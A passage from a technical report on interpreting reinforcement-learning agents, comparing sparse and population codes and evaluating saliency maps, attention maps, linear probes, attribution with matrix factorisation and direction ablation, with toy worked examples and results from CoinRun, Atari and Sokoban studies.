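| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every agent completed more than 99 per cent of its own training levels, so training scores did not reveal these differences. One agent trained on 100 levels had a value function that rose smoothly as it played, which suggests that it had memorised how long each level would take. The features behind this value function responded to irrelevant background objects.

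The team drew the "diversity hypothesis" from these results. It says that an agent tends to develop readable features at a given level of abstraction, from colour patterns through objects to the rules of the game, if and only if its training is varied enough at that level. An agent that sees only a few layouts can do well by memorising them, without learning what a saw looks like in general. The team expects variety to produce readable features often rather than always, because a feature must also be useful for the task. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects but has few visual patterns and simple rules. The team found readable features for objects, while the earlier layers seemed to have memorised colour patterns and the later ones contained mixtures that were hard to decipher.

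The team calls the hypothesis "highly unproven". The ratings were subjective. For the same agent, trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and another rated 8.75 per cent. The researchers could sometimes guess the number of training levels from how smooth the value function was. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it. As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 1,000, the agents got better at unseen levels, but their features became no easier to interpret.

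This experiment measured interpretability, not sparsity. The rated features were weighted combinations of channels, which can be easy to interpret even if most of the layer's units are active. Finding out whether variety also produces sparse or localised codes would require counting active units and running restricted probes on the same agents.

### Easier to read, or only easier to train?

Pan and colleagues suggest that sparse features can be more interpretable because only a few attributes are active for each input. Their experiments tested how well the agents learned and how much their activity overlapped, but not whether the features were more interpretable.

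An FTA layer can even give an observer more active units to examine than an ordinary layer. It turns the agent's 64 sums into 1,280 units, of which 14 per cent, or about 180, are active at a time. An ordinary layer with one unit per sum can have at most 64 active. The active units also do not identify the state very well. In Lunar Lander, the units active in both of two states made up 8 per cent of the layer on average, so more than half of the units active in one state were also active in the other.

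Binning also can't separate things that the sum has mixed. Suppose a coin and a gap each add 0.3 to the sum z in the four-bin example. Either one alone puts z in the second bin, so that bin has mixed selectivity, although it is inactive most of the time. When both are present, z is 0.6 and the third bin responds. An observer can tell from the bins how many of the two are present, but if there is only one, not which it is.

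Liu and colleagues' maps of 20 randomly chosen units in Puddle World are better evidence for readability. In the sparse network, each unit responded only in a small region of the world, whereas some units in the ordinary network responded across much of it. One can describe a local unit by pointing to a place on the map, because the state in Puddle World is just a position in two dimensions. Even a small region in the space of all possible game screens may have no simple description.

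### Sparse wiring

A designer can make the weights sparse instead of the activity by removing connections. This limits how many inputs each unit can combine, but many units can still respond to one input. For example, the coin readout for the toy population code has nonzero weights from only two of the four units, even though half of the units are active in every state. Sparse weights may still help an observer, because there are fewer units to check when explaining an output.

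Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, compared six kinds of compact policy network, including the neural circuit policy, which has sparse wiring. They stress that a small network isn't necessarily easy to interpret, because several behaviours can be spread across the same few units. For each unit, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the true state of the world. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "the pendulum is left of upright and swinging clockwise". Units with fewer and shorter rules should be easier to explain.

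They also used the mutual information gap to measure how clearly each rule belonged to a single unit. The gap is the information that the best unit carries about a rule minus the information that the second-best unit carries, divided by the total needed to know whether the rule applies. Without a correction for overlapping rules, the gap for the coin in the toy codes is 0.85 in the local code and 0 in the population code, where all four units carry the same amount of information about the coin.

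The neural circuit policy did best on most of these measures. In a task where a simulated two-legged cheetah had to run, it needed 3.9 rules per unit on average, against 5.6 to 6.0 for the other networks, and its information gap was 0.22, against 0.15 to 0.19. It also had the highest average reward, so being easier to read did not visibly hurt its performance there. One of its units followed the phases of the cheetah's gait, and another peaked when the cheetah was about to trip. In a driving task, its information gap was 0.39, against 0.20 or less for the other networks, but a standard recurrent network needed slightly fewer and shorter rules.

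These scores are a proxy for human understanding. Wang, Xiao and colleagues based the rule counts on an earlier study in which people took longer over larger explanations and were less satisfied with them, but that study tested people on sets of rules, not on robot policies. The rules can include only the facts about the world that the researchers supplied, and they describe one moment at a time, so a unit that responds to a sequence of events could get a misleading rule.

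It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from the wiring, because the units of a neural circuit policy follow different equations from the units of most of the other networks. In the version for balancing a pendulum, each of the three inputs connects to only four of the ten units in the next layer. But each of those ten units connects to three of the four units that the researchers interpreted, so the connections into the interpreted units are hardly sparse. Training the same kind of unit with full and with sparse wiring would show whether the missing connections made the policy easier to explain.

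## How does the code affect pictures of what an agent attends to?

In this section, an agent "attends to" something only in the sense that its network's activity or output depends on it. A saliency map shows which parts of the game frame influence the network's output. Other pictures show what activates a single unit or channel. If the network has an attention mechanism, researchers can also draw its weights over the frame. The code matters most for pictures of single units. A saliency map of the output usually looks the same whether the hidden layers use a population code or a localised one, if the network computes the same function.

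### Saliency maps of the output

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient. If f(x) is an output, such as the value or the score of one action, and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, then the pixel's saliency is

Gᵢ = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the network's output changes when only that pixel gets brighter. It takes little computation, because one backward pass through the network gives it for every pixel. But maps of the gradient are often hard to read. One likely reason is that changing a frame along the gradient tends to produce a picture that could never occur in the game.

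Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, measured instead what happens when a small region of the frame loses its detail. They blurred the frame I around a point (i, j):

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades smoothly with distance, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result is blurred near the point and practically unchanged far from it. The point's saliency is half the squared change in the output:

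S_π(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(Φ)‖²

S_V(i, j) = ½ (V(I) − V(Φ))²

The first formula is for the policy and the second is for the value. In the first, π_u lists the scores of the actions before the network turns them into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues computed both formulas at every fifth pixel in each direction, which requires 256 blurred versions of each 80-by-80 frame.

Suppose the frame has only two pixels. The first has brightness 1 when a coin is present, the second has brightness 1 when a key is present, and the value is twice the first plus the second. With both objects present, the value is 3 and the gradient is 2 for the coin and 1 for the key. Blacking out the coin lowers the value by 2, and blacking out the key lowers it by 1. The perturbation score is half the square of the change, so the coin scores 2 and the key scores 0.5. Squaring turns a ratio of 2 to 1 into one of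 4 to 1. It also removes the sign, so an enemy that lowered the value by 1 would score 0.5 as well.

To check their saliency maps, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert player and added a few pixels to the top of each frame. For some agents these pixels revealed the expert's action, and for the others they were random. Both groups scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The maps clearly showed the difference in all three games tested. Of 31 students who watched videos of two Breakout agents, 35.5 per cent thought the agent without the useful cue had the more robust strategy. After they also saw the maps, 58.1 per cent thought so.

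Without a planted cue, the maps are harder to interpret. Just before one agent's winning shot in Pong, its map covered its paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the ball and the opponent were so predictable that the agent hardly needed to look at them, and that it had overfitted to this opponent. But the blur affects only the current frame, and the agent's recurrent layer carried over information from earlier ones. An agent that remembered the ball's path could produce the same map, even if it played well against other opponents. When the researchers shrank the agent's memory by 1 per cent, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. This fits the memory explanation, though they noted that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

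Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* that perturbation maps also miss decisions that depend on something being absent. If an agent moves forward because there is no enemy ahead, blurring the empty space leaves it empty, so its score stays near zero.

### Different codes, same map

In the two-pixel example, suppose that a hidden layer has two rectified units, u₁ for the coin and u₂ for the key. This is a localised code, and the value is 2u₁ + u₂. Now replace the two activations with

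r₁ = (u₁ + u₂) / √2

r₂ = (u₂ − u₁) / √2

This rotates the layer's activity by 45 degrees. A coin alone was (1, 0) and is now (0.71, −0.71), so both units help represent it. The next layer undoes the rotation by computing the value as (3r₁ − r₂) / √2, which equals 2u₁ + u₂ for every frame. The gradient is still 2 for the coin and 1 for the key, and the perturbation scores are still 2 and 0.5.

The same argument works for a layer of any size. Let h be the layer's activations after the nonlinearity, W the next layer's weights and R a rotation. If we replace h with Rh and W with WRᵀ, the next layer receives

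(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

These sums are unchanged, so the output is the same for every possible frame, including every blurred one. All gradients and perturbation scores are therefore unchanged too. In a convolutional layer, we apply the same rotation to the channels at every position.

Output maps are therefore just as informative for an agent with a population code as for one with a sparse code, but an observer can't tell from them which kind of code the agent has. Training an agent to have a sparse code may still change its maps, because the agent may learn to compute something different.

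Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, found that output maps are stable across training runs. They trained agents with PPO on six Atari games, with five random seeds per game, and drew perturbation maps for the same 100 frames of each game. The average correlation between two agents' maps was 0.924. Different seeds would usually give individual units different roles, so this agreement fits the rotation argument, but the researchers did not compare the hidden layers. The maps did change with the agents' goals. In Breakout, the maps centred on the ball when agents discounted future rewards fairly steeply, and on the number of remaining lives when they hardly discounted at all.

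Layer-wise relevance propagation, a common way of drawing saliency maps, is an exception to the rotation argument. It starts with the output and divides it among the units below, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. In the version that Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, used, unit i receives

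Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ′ xᵢ′wᵢ′ⱼ⁺] Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the unit's activation, Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the layer above, and wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight between them, or zero if the weight is negative. Because the rule treats each unit and each weight's sign separately, its result depends on the choice of axes. In the localised toy network, the coin receives a relevance of 2 and the key a relevance of 1. In the rotated network, r₂ is zero when both objects are present, so r₁ receives the full relevance of 3 and passes half to each pixel.

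| Picture, with both objects present | Localised code (coin, key) | Rotated code (coin, key) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the value | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Perturbation score of the value | 2, 0.5 | 2, 0.5 |
| Relevance propagated from the value | 2, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Gradient of the first unit | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Gradient of the second unit | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 |

### Pictures of single units

The last two rows of the table show why the code matters so much for pictures of single units. Each unit's picture shows one object with the localised code but both objects with the rotated code, which could easily lead an observer to conclude that the network doesn't distinguish coins from keys.

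Three kinds of picture commonly show what an agent attends to. An activation map shows where in the frame a channel is active. A gallery of image patches shows what activated the channel most strongly, and Such and colleagues used one to check their submarine channel. A synthesised input is an image that a computer builds from random noise, changing the pixels step by step to increase the unit's activation.

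A gallery can reveal a population code or hide it. In the four-unit population code from the start of the report, unit 1 fires for both coins and gaps. If it fired equally strongly for both, its gallery would show a mixture. If it reached 1.0 for coins and only 0.9 for gaps, the patches that activate it most might all show coins, and it would look like a coin detector. A gallery for the sum of units 1 and 2 would correctly show only coins, but the observer has to know which units to add before making it.

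The team that trained the CoinRun agent made galleries for 16 weighted combinations of channels in the third convolutional layer, using a few thousand frames of the agent's play. Many had simple labels, such as "coin" or "left edge of box", but others needed two descriptions joined by "or", such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The team then made a second kind of gallery by choosing, for each position in the frame, the picture that produced the strongest response there. This showed that one combination responds to both coins and the velocity square. A single gallery of the strongest patches could have missed one of the two responses.

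Synthesised inputs failed almost completely on the same agent. In image classifiers, the method can produce recognisable patterns for units deep in the network, but for CoinRun it gave only featureless clouds of colour, except in the first layer. The pictures did not noticeably improve when the team shifted the image randomly during the search, penalised extreme colours, tried other objectives, or built images for combinations of channels instead of single ones. Retraining the agent on randomly generated characters and objects, and on frames with added noise, did not noticeably help either.

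A population code is unlikely to explain this failure. Galleries of real frames gave clear pictures for the same layer, and using weighted combinations of channels didn't make the synthesised images clearer. The team's explanation is that CoinRun demands little visual ability. An agent can recognise an object from a small configuration of pixels, a shortcut that works on game frames but gives unpredictable results on the unnatural images that the search explores. On Atari, only one of the six images that Such and colleagues synthesised for Freeway agents was clear. An unclear image is therefore weak evidence about the code, since the search can fail even when the unit responds to something simple.

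### Attention built into the network

Instead of analysing a finished network, a designer can make the agent choose where to take information from. Mott and colleagues trained such an agent on 57 Atari games. Convolutional layers followed by a recurrent layer turn each frame into a grid of 27 by 20 positions. Each position has a key K, which describes it for the purpose of searching, and a value V, which holds the information to pass on. (This "value" is a list of numbers and has nothing to do with the value function.) A second recurrent network, which chooses the actions, sends out four queries at each step, based on its state from the previous step. For each query q, the attention weight of position (i, j) is

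Aᵢⱼ = exp(q · Kᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(q · K)

where the sum runs over all positions. The answer to the query is the weighted sum of the values:

a = Σ Aᵢⱼ Vᵢⱼ

Summing the values across positions would lose their locations, so the designers attached a fixed location code to every key and value, bringing each value to 184 numbers. The values across the grid total 99,360 numbers, but only four answers of 184 numbers each reach the part of the network that chooses the action.

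Because of this bottleneck, the current frame can influence the action only through the four weighted sums, so a position with zero weight in all four has no influence at that step. However, the exponential formula never gives exactly zero, and many small weights can add up. Suppose one position scores 5 against the query and the other 539 score 1. The first position is then about 55 times as bright as any other on the map, but it has only 9 per cent of the total weight, so most of the answer comes from positions that look dark.

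Mott and colleagues tested whether their agent relied on the small weights in its attention map. They set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero, rescaled the rest, and let the agent play four games. Its performance did not drop, so in those games the bright regions contained most of the information the agent used.

The guarantee applies to positions in the grid, not to single pixels. With the filter sizes that Mott and colleagues report, each position depends on a patch of about 36 by 36 pixels in the current frame, and the recurrent layer adds information from wider areas of earlier frames. The agent can also act on what it remembers from previous answers. Mott and colleagues say that the maps don't necessarily show everything that goes into a decision.

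An attention map also shows where information comes from, but not how the units encode it. If we rotate the keys and queries together, every product q · K stays the same, and so does the map. We can also rotate the values and undo the rotation in the next layer. A bright spot on an enemy may therefore stand for one unit that detects enemies or for a pattern over all the units at that position.

The agent with the bottleneck had a median score of 407.1 per cent, on a scale where 100 per cent is human performance, against 284.5 per cent for a standard network without attention. Mott and colleagues also drew perturbation maps for the agent in Ms. Pac-Man. The policy's map corresponded to the attention map of one query, and the value function's map to that of another query, which followed possible future paths through the maze.

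Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, added a simpler attention module to a standard Atari network and trained it on six games with five seeds each. The names of their two versions, "Sparse" and "Dense", refer to the convolutional layers, not to how many units are active. The Sparse version scored about as well as the network without attention. The Dense version's filters each cover a smaller part of the frame, which made the maps sharper but lowered the scores. The sharpness of an attention map can thus depend on filter size.

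### From single pictures to measurements

A researcher who looks at a few maps can easily notice only those that fit a story. Beylier and colleagues therefore converted the maps to numbers and compared many agents. They created three versions of Pong: one with a single ball, one with a second ball that earned no points, and one in which both balls earned points. They trained 50 agents on each version with A2C and analysed 150 frames in which every object was visible.

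Their analysis goes through the last hidden layer. Relevance propagation first finds the smallest set of units that accounts for 90 per cent of the output's relevance. A second pass from each of these units shows which pixels it depends on. The "hierarchical attention" on object o is

h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) Rₒᵏ(x)

where N is the number of frames, Rₖ(x) is the relevance of unit k to the output in frame x, and Rₒᵏ(x) is the relevance of the object's pixels to unit k. Agents trained with the worthless second ball gave more weight to the ball that earned points, but they had not learned to ignore the other. When both balls earned points, agents slightly favoured the second ball.

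A second measure, "combinatorial attention", identifies which objects a single unit depends on together. An object counts if it is more than a quarter as relevant to the unit as the unit's most relevant object. In all three versions, the relevant units mostly depended on the balls alone or on a ball together with one of the paddles. The pictures can't show whether a unit that depends on a ball and a paddle has mixed selectivity or represents a single fact, such as the distance between them.

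These measures depend on the hidden axes in two ways, because they select individual units and relevance propagation works unit by unit. Two agents that play identically could get different results if their codes differed. The number of units in the 90 per cent set would be a useful measure of how widely a decision is spread over the layer, but the researchers used the set only to reduce noise and computing time.

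In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Selder, Fleig and colleagues (2025) applied the hierarchical measure to agents trained with four learning algorithms on four Atari games, with ten agents for each combination: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a version of DQN that estimates the whole distribution of future rewards. Early in training, agents shifted their attention in similar ways under all four algorithms. By the end, the DQN and QR-DQN agents in Breakout gave about 60 per cent of their measured attention to the bricks, while the A2C and PPO agents gave about 20 per cent. Skill alone doesn't explain this difference, since QR-DQN scored roughly the same as A2C and PPO.

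Selder and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other kinds of saliency map, using five agents per algorithm, and found the same reliance on bricks. In one of these checks, they blurred the frame and measured how far the last hidden layer's activity moved. Rotating the activity space doesn't change distances, so this result doesn't depend on how the layer divides information among its units.

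### Do diffuse maps show a population code?

Results from two different curious agents suggest, but do not establish, that focused maps go with sparse codes and diffuse maps with population codes. The curious agent in Obstacle Tower had a very sparse code. In a later study, *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) trained five agents on ten levels of CoinRun for a million steps each. The maps of the agent with a curiosity reward gradually came to focus on platform edges and collectible objects, while those of a DQN agent stayed diffuse and often highlighted the wrong places.

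The study's numbers don't clearly support this description. In its table, the maps' coverage is 37.6 per cent for the curious agent and 28.1 per cent for DQN, the lowest of the five, so DQN had the narrower maps by this measure. The study also covers only one environment and does not report whether the results held across several random seeds.

Even if the difference is real, it may come from how well the agents learned. DQN's rewards stayed low throughout training, and weak agents often have unfocused maps. Greydanus and colleagues found unfocused maps early in the training of agents that later played Breakout and Space Invaders well. Guo and colleagues found that early maps follow simple visual properties such as colour and brightness more than later ones do. The agents also trained on only ten levels for a million steps, while the earlier CoinRun agent trained for two billion steps.

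The maps also depend on the method used to produce them. Selder and colleagues made four kinds of map for the same Pong agents. Gradient maps, smoothed gradient maps, and perturbation maps all placed more than 60 per cent of the saliency on the background, while relevance propagation placed more of it on the objects. The agents' codes were the same in every case, so the difference can't come from the code.

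Pandev's comparison used Grad-CAM, which weights each channel's activation map by the average gradient of the output with respect to that channel and sums the weighted maps. Rotating the channels changes the activations and the gradients in matching ways, so the sum stays the same. A Grad-CAM map therefore cannot show whether the channels it combines form a population code.

A localised code can also produce a diffuse map, and a population code can produce a focused one. A single unit that detects scene changes by measuring the brightness of the whole screen would produce a map covering the entire frame. A hundred units that each contributed a hundredth of the evidence for a coin would produce a map with one bright spot at the coin.

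None of these studies compared output maps with a count of active units in the same agents. Pandev trained an autoencoder for each agent, but on the frames the agent had seen rather than on its hidden-layer activations, so the results describe the agent's surroundings more than its code. A direct test would train several agents with and without a penalty on unit activity, check that they play equally well, and compare their codes and maps on the same frames. If the sparse agents had more focused maps, that would suggest the penalty had changed what they respond to, since a change of axes alone can't alter a map based on gradients or perturbations.

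### Testing what a map suggests

An observer can misread why a region matters even when the map correctly shows that it does. In Breakout, strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. Greydanus and colleagues saw the value function's map light up at the far left of the wall and stay lit for 70 frames, and they concluded that the agent had entered a "tunneling mode". But the value function might respond to a nearly finished tunnel without the policy aiming at it. To test this, one could move the opening elsewhere in the wall while leaving the ball and paddle in place. If the agent is aiming at the tunnel, its shots should follow the opening.

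This is a counterfactual test, because it compares what the agent did with what it would have done in a slightly different situation. Atrey, Clary and Jensen argued for such tests in *Exploratory not explanatory* (2019), and used them to check common hypotheses about how Atari agents play. Selder and colleagues say the paper found that researchers had experimentally verified only 7 per cent of interpretability claims, and add that explaining a few chosen maps after the fact invites confirmation bias.

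Some studies had already included such tests. Mott and colleagues inserted an image of a fish into Seaquest frames, at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and the agent approached it and fired. The shot couldn't destroy the fish, because it existed only in the picture, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that the agent responds to the fish rather than to a memorised sequence, though it comes from a single illustrated case.

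Beylier and colleagues tested whether attention to a ball predicted behaviour in 100 situations where two balls arrived at the same time, too far apart for the agent to hit both. Agents tended to hit the ball they had attended to more. Those trained with the worthless second ball still hit it sometimes, as expected from their attention maps. This links attention to behaviour across groups of agents, but the groups also had different rewards, which could have shaped both.

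Selder and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks for the Breakout agents. DQN and QR-DQN agents, which had attended much more to the bricks, lost almost their entire score at some points in training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The attention maps had therefore pointed to a weakness that ordinary scores did not reveal. But the comparison involves only four algorithms, and DQN and QR-DQN are closely related, so something else they share might make them fragile. The evidence would be stronger if, among agents trained with the same algorithm, those that attended most to the bricks also lost the most.

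## How can a decision be read from a population code?

To read a population code, a researcher measures activity along a direction, such as the coin's direction (1, 1, 0, 0) in the toy code, instead of in a single unit. If h is the list of a layer's activations and w is the list of weights that define the direction, the reading is the weighted sum w · h. This also works for localised codes, and rotating the layer's activity leaves the reading unchanged if w rotates with it.

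Finding w is the hard part. A linear probe learns it from labelled examples, while factorised attribution finds it without labels, from patterns in how the layer affects an output. Neither method changes the network, so researchers also add or remove a direction and watch what the agent does.

### Learning a direction from labels

For a fact with several possible classes, a linear probe gives each class k a score:

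lₖ = wₖ · g

Here g is the list of activations, and the probe's answer is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights wₖ until the answers fit the labels as well as possible, while the network stays fixed.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to look for plans in a Sokoban agent. Its network has three recurrent layers of 32 channels, like the one in which Taufeeque and colleagues found channels for planned moves, and it repeats its computation three times before each move. For every square of the 8-by-8 board, they trained the probes to predict from which side the agent would next step onto the square, and in which direction it would next push a box off it. The labels were up, down, left, right and never, and came from what the agent went on to do.

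The smallest probe takes as input only the 32 activations at the square in question and has 160 weights. A larger one takes the activations from a patch of 3 by 3 squares and has 1,440 weights. Bush and colleagues trained the same probes on the raw board as a baseline. They needed this baseline because a network's activations contain no information that wasn't in its input, as *Before the Choice* (2026) points out for deterministic models. However, a network can make that information easier to read.

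Most squares get the answer "never", so Bush and colleagues averaged the F1 scores of the five classes instead of counting correct answers. The table gives these averages, calculated from their class scores, for the agent's moves in the third layer and for box pushes in the second layer.

| What the probe sees | Agent's moves, from the network | Agent's moves, from the board | Box pushes, from the network | Box pushes, from the board |
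|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| 3 by 3 squares | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

A wider view improves the baseline a lot but the network's probes only a little, so most of what the network represents about a square is at that square's own position. The plan is therefore localised in space, but not necessarily in a single channel, because even the smallest probe combines all 32 channels at its position.

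The decoded plans also improve with time. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the probes' F1 scores rose. Some levels required the agent to foresee that an early push would block a corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, it needed no extra steps when the corridor had length 2 and three extra steps when it had length 14. The agent seems to extend its plan backwards from the far end, which takes longer in longer corridors.

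*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applies the probes for the agent's moves to four other recurrent Sokoban agents with between one and eight layers. On 906 levels that all four solved, the plan decoded from the four-layer agent was at first more complete than the one decoded from the two-layer agent, but the two-layer agent's plan caught up within a few steps. The comparison involves no interventions, so it shows what the probes can decode but not whether the agents act on it.

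A powerful probe might solve the task itself instead of reading the network's solution. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) checks for this by varying the size of nonlinear probes on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that navigated a grid. The best probe predicted the next action 66.49 per cent of the time (chance is 25 per cent) and whole five-step plans 7.3 per cent of the time (chance is about 0.1 per cent). If the probes had been solving the task themselves, larger ones should have done consistently better, but two-layer probes often beat four-layer ones.

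### Information present and information used

A probe can find information that the agent never uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this gap between probe and model a main limitation of the method and says that early work largely assumed the model uses what the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions that the gap can arise because activations may still contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads.

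The toy population code has the same problem. The agent's coin readout adds units 1 and 2. Unit 3 is on exactly when unit 2 is off, and unit 4 exactly when unit 1 is off, so a probe can find every coin with the rule "units 3 and 4 are both off". This rule is perfectly accurate but doesn't show how the agent recognises coins. If we hold units 3 and 4 at zero, the probe's output is "coin" in every frame, while the agent's own coin readout works as before.

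In real networks, too, a probe can recover information that does not determine the output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on a language model's final layer recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739 on trials where the model had given a wrong one. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the opposite in the middle layers of image networks that count objects. Replacing the activations in the parts of the network that correspond to the objects changed the answer, though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those parts, but replacing their activations no longer affected the answer.

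The evidence closest to trained agents comes from Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*. His agents choose about half of the symbols in a string, and the rest are random. The symbols change the state of a hidden automaton, a machine with a few states and fixed rules, and the agent earns a reward if the last state is an accepting one. Since the rules are known, Allchin could compute the best achievable success rate and check a probe against the true state at every step. In a task where the string had to end in 1000, the probe read the state from the network with an accuracy 62 percentage points above that of always naming the most common state, but the agent reached only 41 per cent of the best achievable success rate.

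Allchin tested whether such agents ignored the state by editing the activity along the probe's direction, on a similar task with strings that had to end in 101. Across five agents that differed only in their random seed, the edit produced, in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, the action that the automaton's rules predict, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for random edits of the same size. Two agents were at the random level and three were above it. A probe's accuracy therefore can't be taken as a measure of how much an agent uses the state, even when the task and the training method stay the same.

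Some controls test only the probe. The best known, which *Before the Choice* credits to Hewitt and Liang, compares the probe's accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on arbitrary labels, which it can only memorise. This guards against a probe that is too flexible, but it doesn't help with the toy probe, which read real information from units that the agent's coin readout ignores.

### Attributing an output to a hidden layer

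Attribution starts from an output, so it gives credit only to activity that affects that output. Let a be the activations of a hidden layer and F the part of the network that computes the value from them. The simplest method multiplies each activation by the gradient of F. The team that trained the CoinRun agent used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient while the whole layer grows from zero to its actual activity:

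attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying unit by unit. The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), so they divide the full change in value among the units. In practice, the team averaged the gradient at ten values of α, from 0.1 to 1.

Suppose a layer has two channels that respond to coins and one that responds to enemies, and the value is

F(a) = min(a₁ + a₂, 1) − 0.4a₃

In a frame with activations 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the value is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The coin channels' combined activation is well past the point where the value stops rising, so their gradients are zero and the simplest method attributes nothing to the coin. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradients as the layer is scaled up from zero. The coin channels' gradients are 1 until the layer reaches half its activity and 0 afterwards, so they average ½. The attributions are 0.75, 0.25 and −0.2, which add up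 to the value of 0.8.

The coin's credit is still divided between two channels. To put it back together, the team used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table X by the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

X ≈ WH

Each row of X holds the attributions at one position in one frame, with one column per channel. Each row of H is a direction, and W gives the strength of every direction in every row of X. Because attributions can be negative, the team entered the positive and negative parts as separate rows.

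Suppose a second frame in the example shows a fainter coin and no enemy, with attributions of 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Two directions then reproduce the attributions for both frames exactly. The first is (0.75, 0.25, 0), with a strength of 1 in the first frame and 0.4 in the second. The other is (0, 0, 1), with a strength of 0.2 in the negative part of the first frame. An observer now sees one coin feature that adds 1 to the first frame's value and one enemy feature that subtracts 0.2.

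NMF doesn't always have a unique solution. For the toy population code, four directions reproduce the table of activations perfectly if each direction is the pattern for one state, and also if each is a single unit. The researcher still has to look at frames to decide what a direction means.

### What the CoinRun agent saw

The CoinRun team applied this method to the third of the agent's five convolutional layers, where features were much easier to interpret than in the other layers. The experiment with different numbers of training levels suggested that these features were interpretable only because the levels varied so much. The team's interface plays a recording of the agent and colours the picture by feature. In one frame, the four features were buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a mixture of the agent itself and enemies moving right. Ten combinations of position and feature made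 up more than 80 per cent of that frame's total attribution, counting both positive and negative attribution.

These directions mostly lay close to single channels, so the CoinRun results show what the method can do when an agent's features are already fairly localised. They are weaker evidence that it can separate the features in a code spread over many channels.

The fully trained agent failed about one level in 200. The team examined a few of these failures step by step. In one, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The agent drifted too far to the right, and the saw came back into view too late. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, stepped down from a box and landed on an enemy. In a third, the platform it was aiming for moved out of view, and the agent didn't move far enough to reach it. The first and third failures come from the agent's lack of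 memory. Unlucky sampling from the action probabilities often contributed too.

To find errors in the value function, the team searched for steps that turned out much better or worse than it had predicted. At one such step, the value rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single frame because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as if it were a coin. At another, the value fell from 94 to 85 per cent, mostly because the agent's own grey-blue figure, crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw feature, though a real buzzsaw was also in the picture. Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did.

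In the case of the false coin, the hidden-layer feature shows that the network treats the shape like a coin, which a saliency map could not have shown. A map of the value would have highlighted the area around the shape, and an observer might have guessed that the agent valued the nearby wall.

Attributions can mislead. A buzzsaw sometimes received positive credit at one position and negative credit right next to it. The team's best guess is that correlated features make the division of credit arbitrary. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so a network that should raise the value by 2 per cent there could add 1 per cent for each, or add 3 per cent for the coin and subtract 1 per cent for the wall. Both give almost the same value, but the second would lead an observer to conclude that the agent dislikes walls.

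### Removing a direction

The team then tested the labels by editing the network. To remove a direction v, they multiplied the next layer's incoming weights by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix. The effect is to delete the part of the activity that lies along v before the next layer reads it. With v = (3, 1, 0), the coin in the example goes from (1.5, 0.5, 0) to zero, and the enemy channel doesn't change. But anything that relied on the first channel alone would go from (1, 0, 0) to (0.1, −0.3, 0), so the edit also damages features whose directions overlap with v.

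One edit removed the buzzsaw direction, and another removed the direction for enemies moving left. The team ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed. They also ran the original agent on levels with invisible buzzsaws.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
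| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

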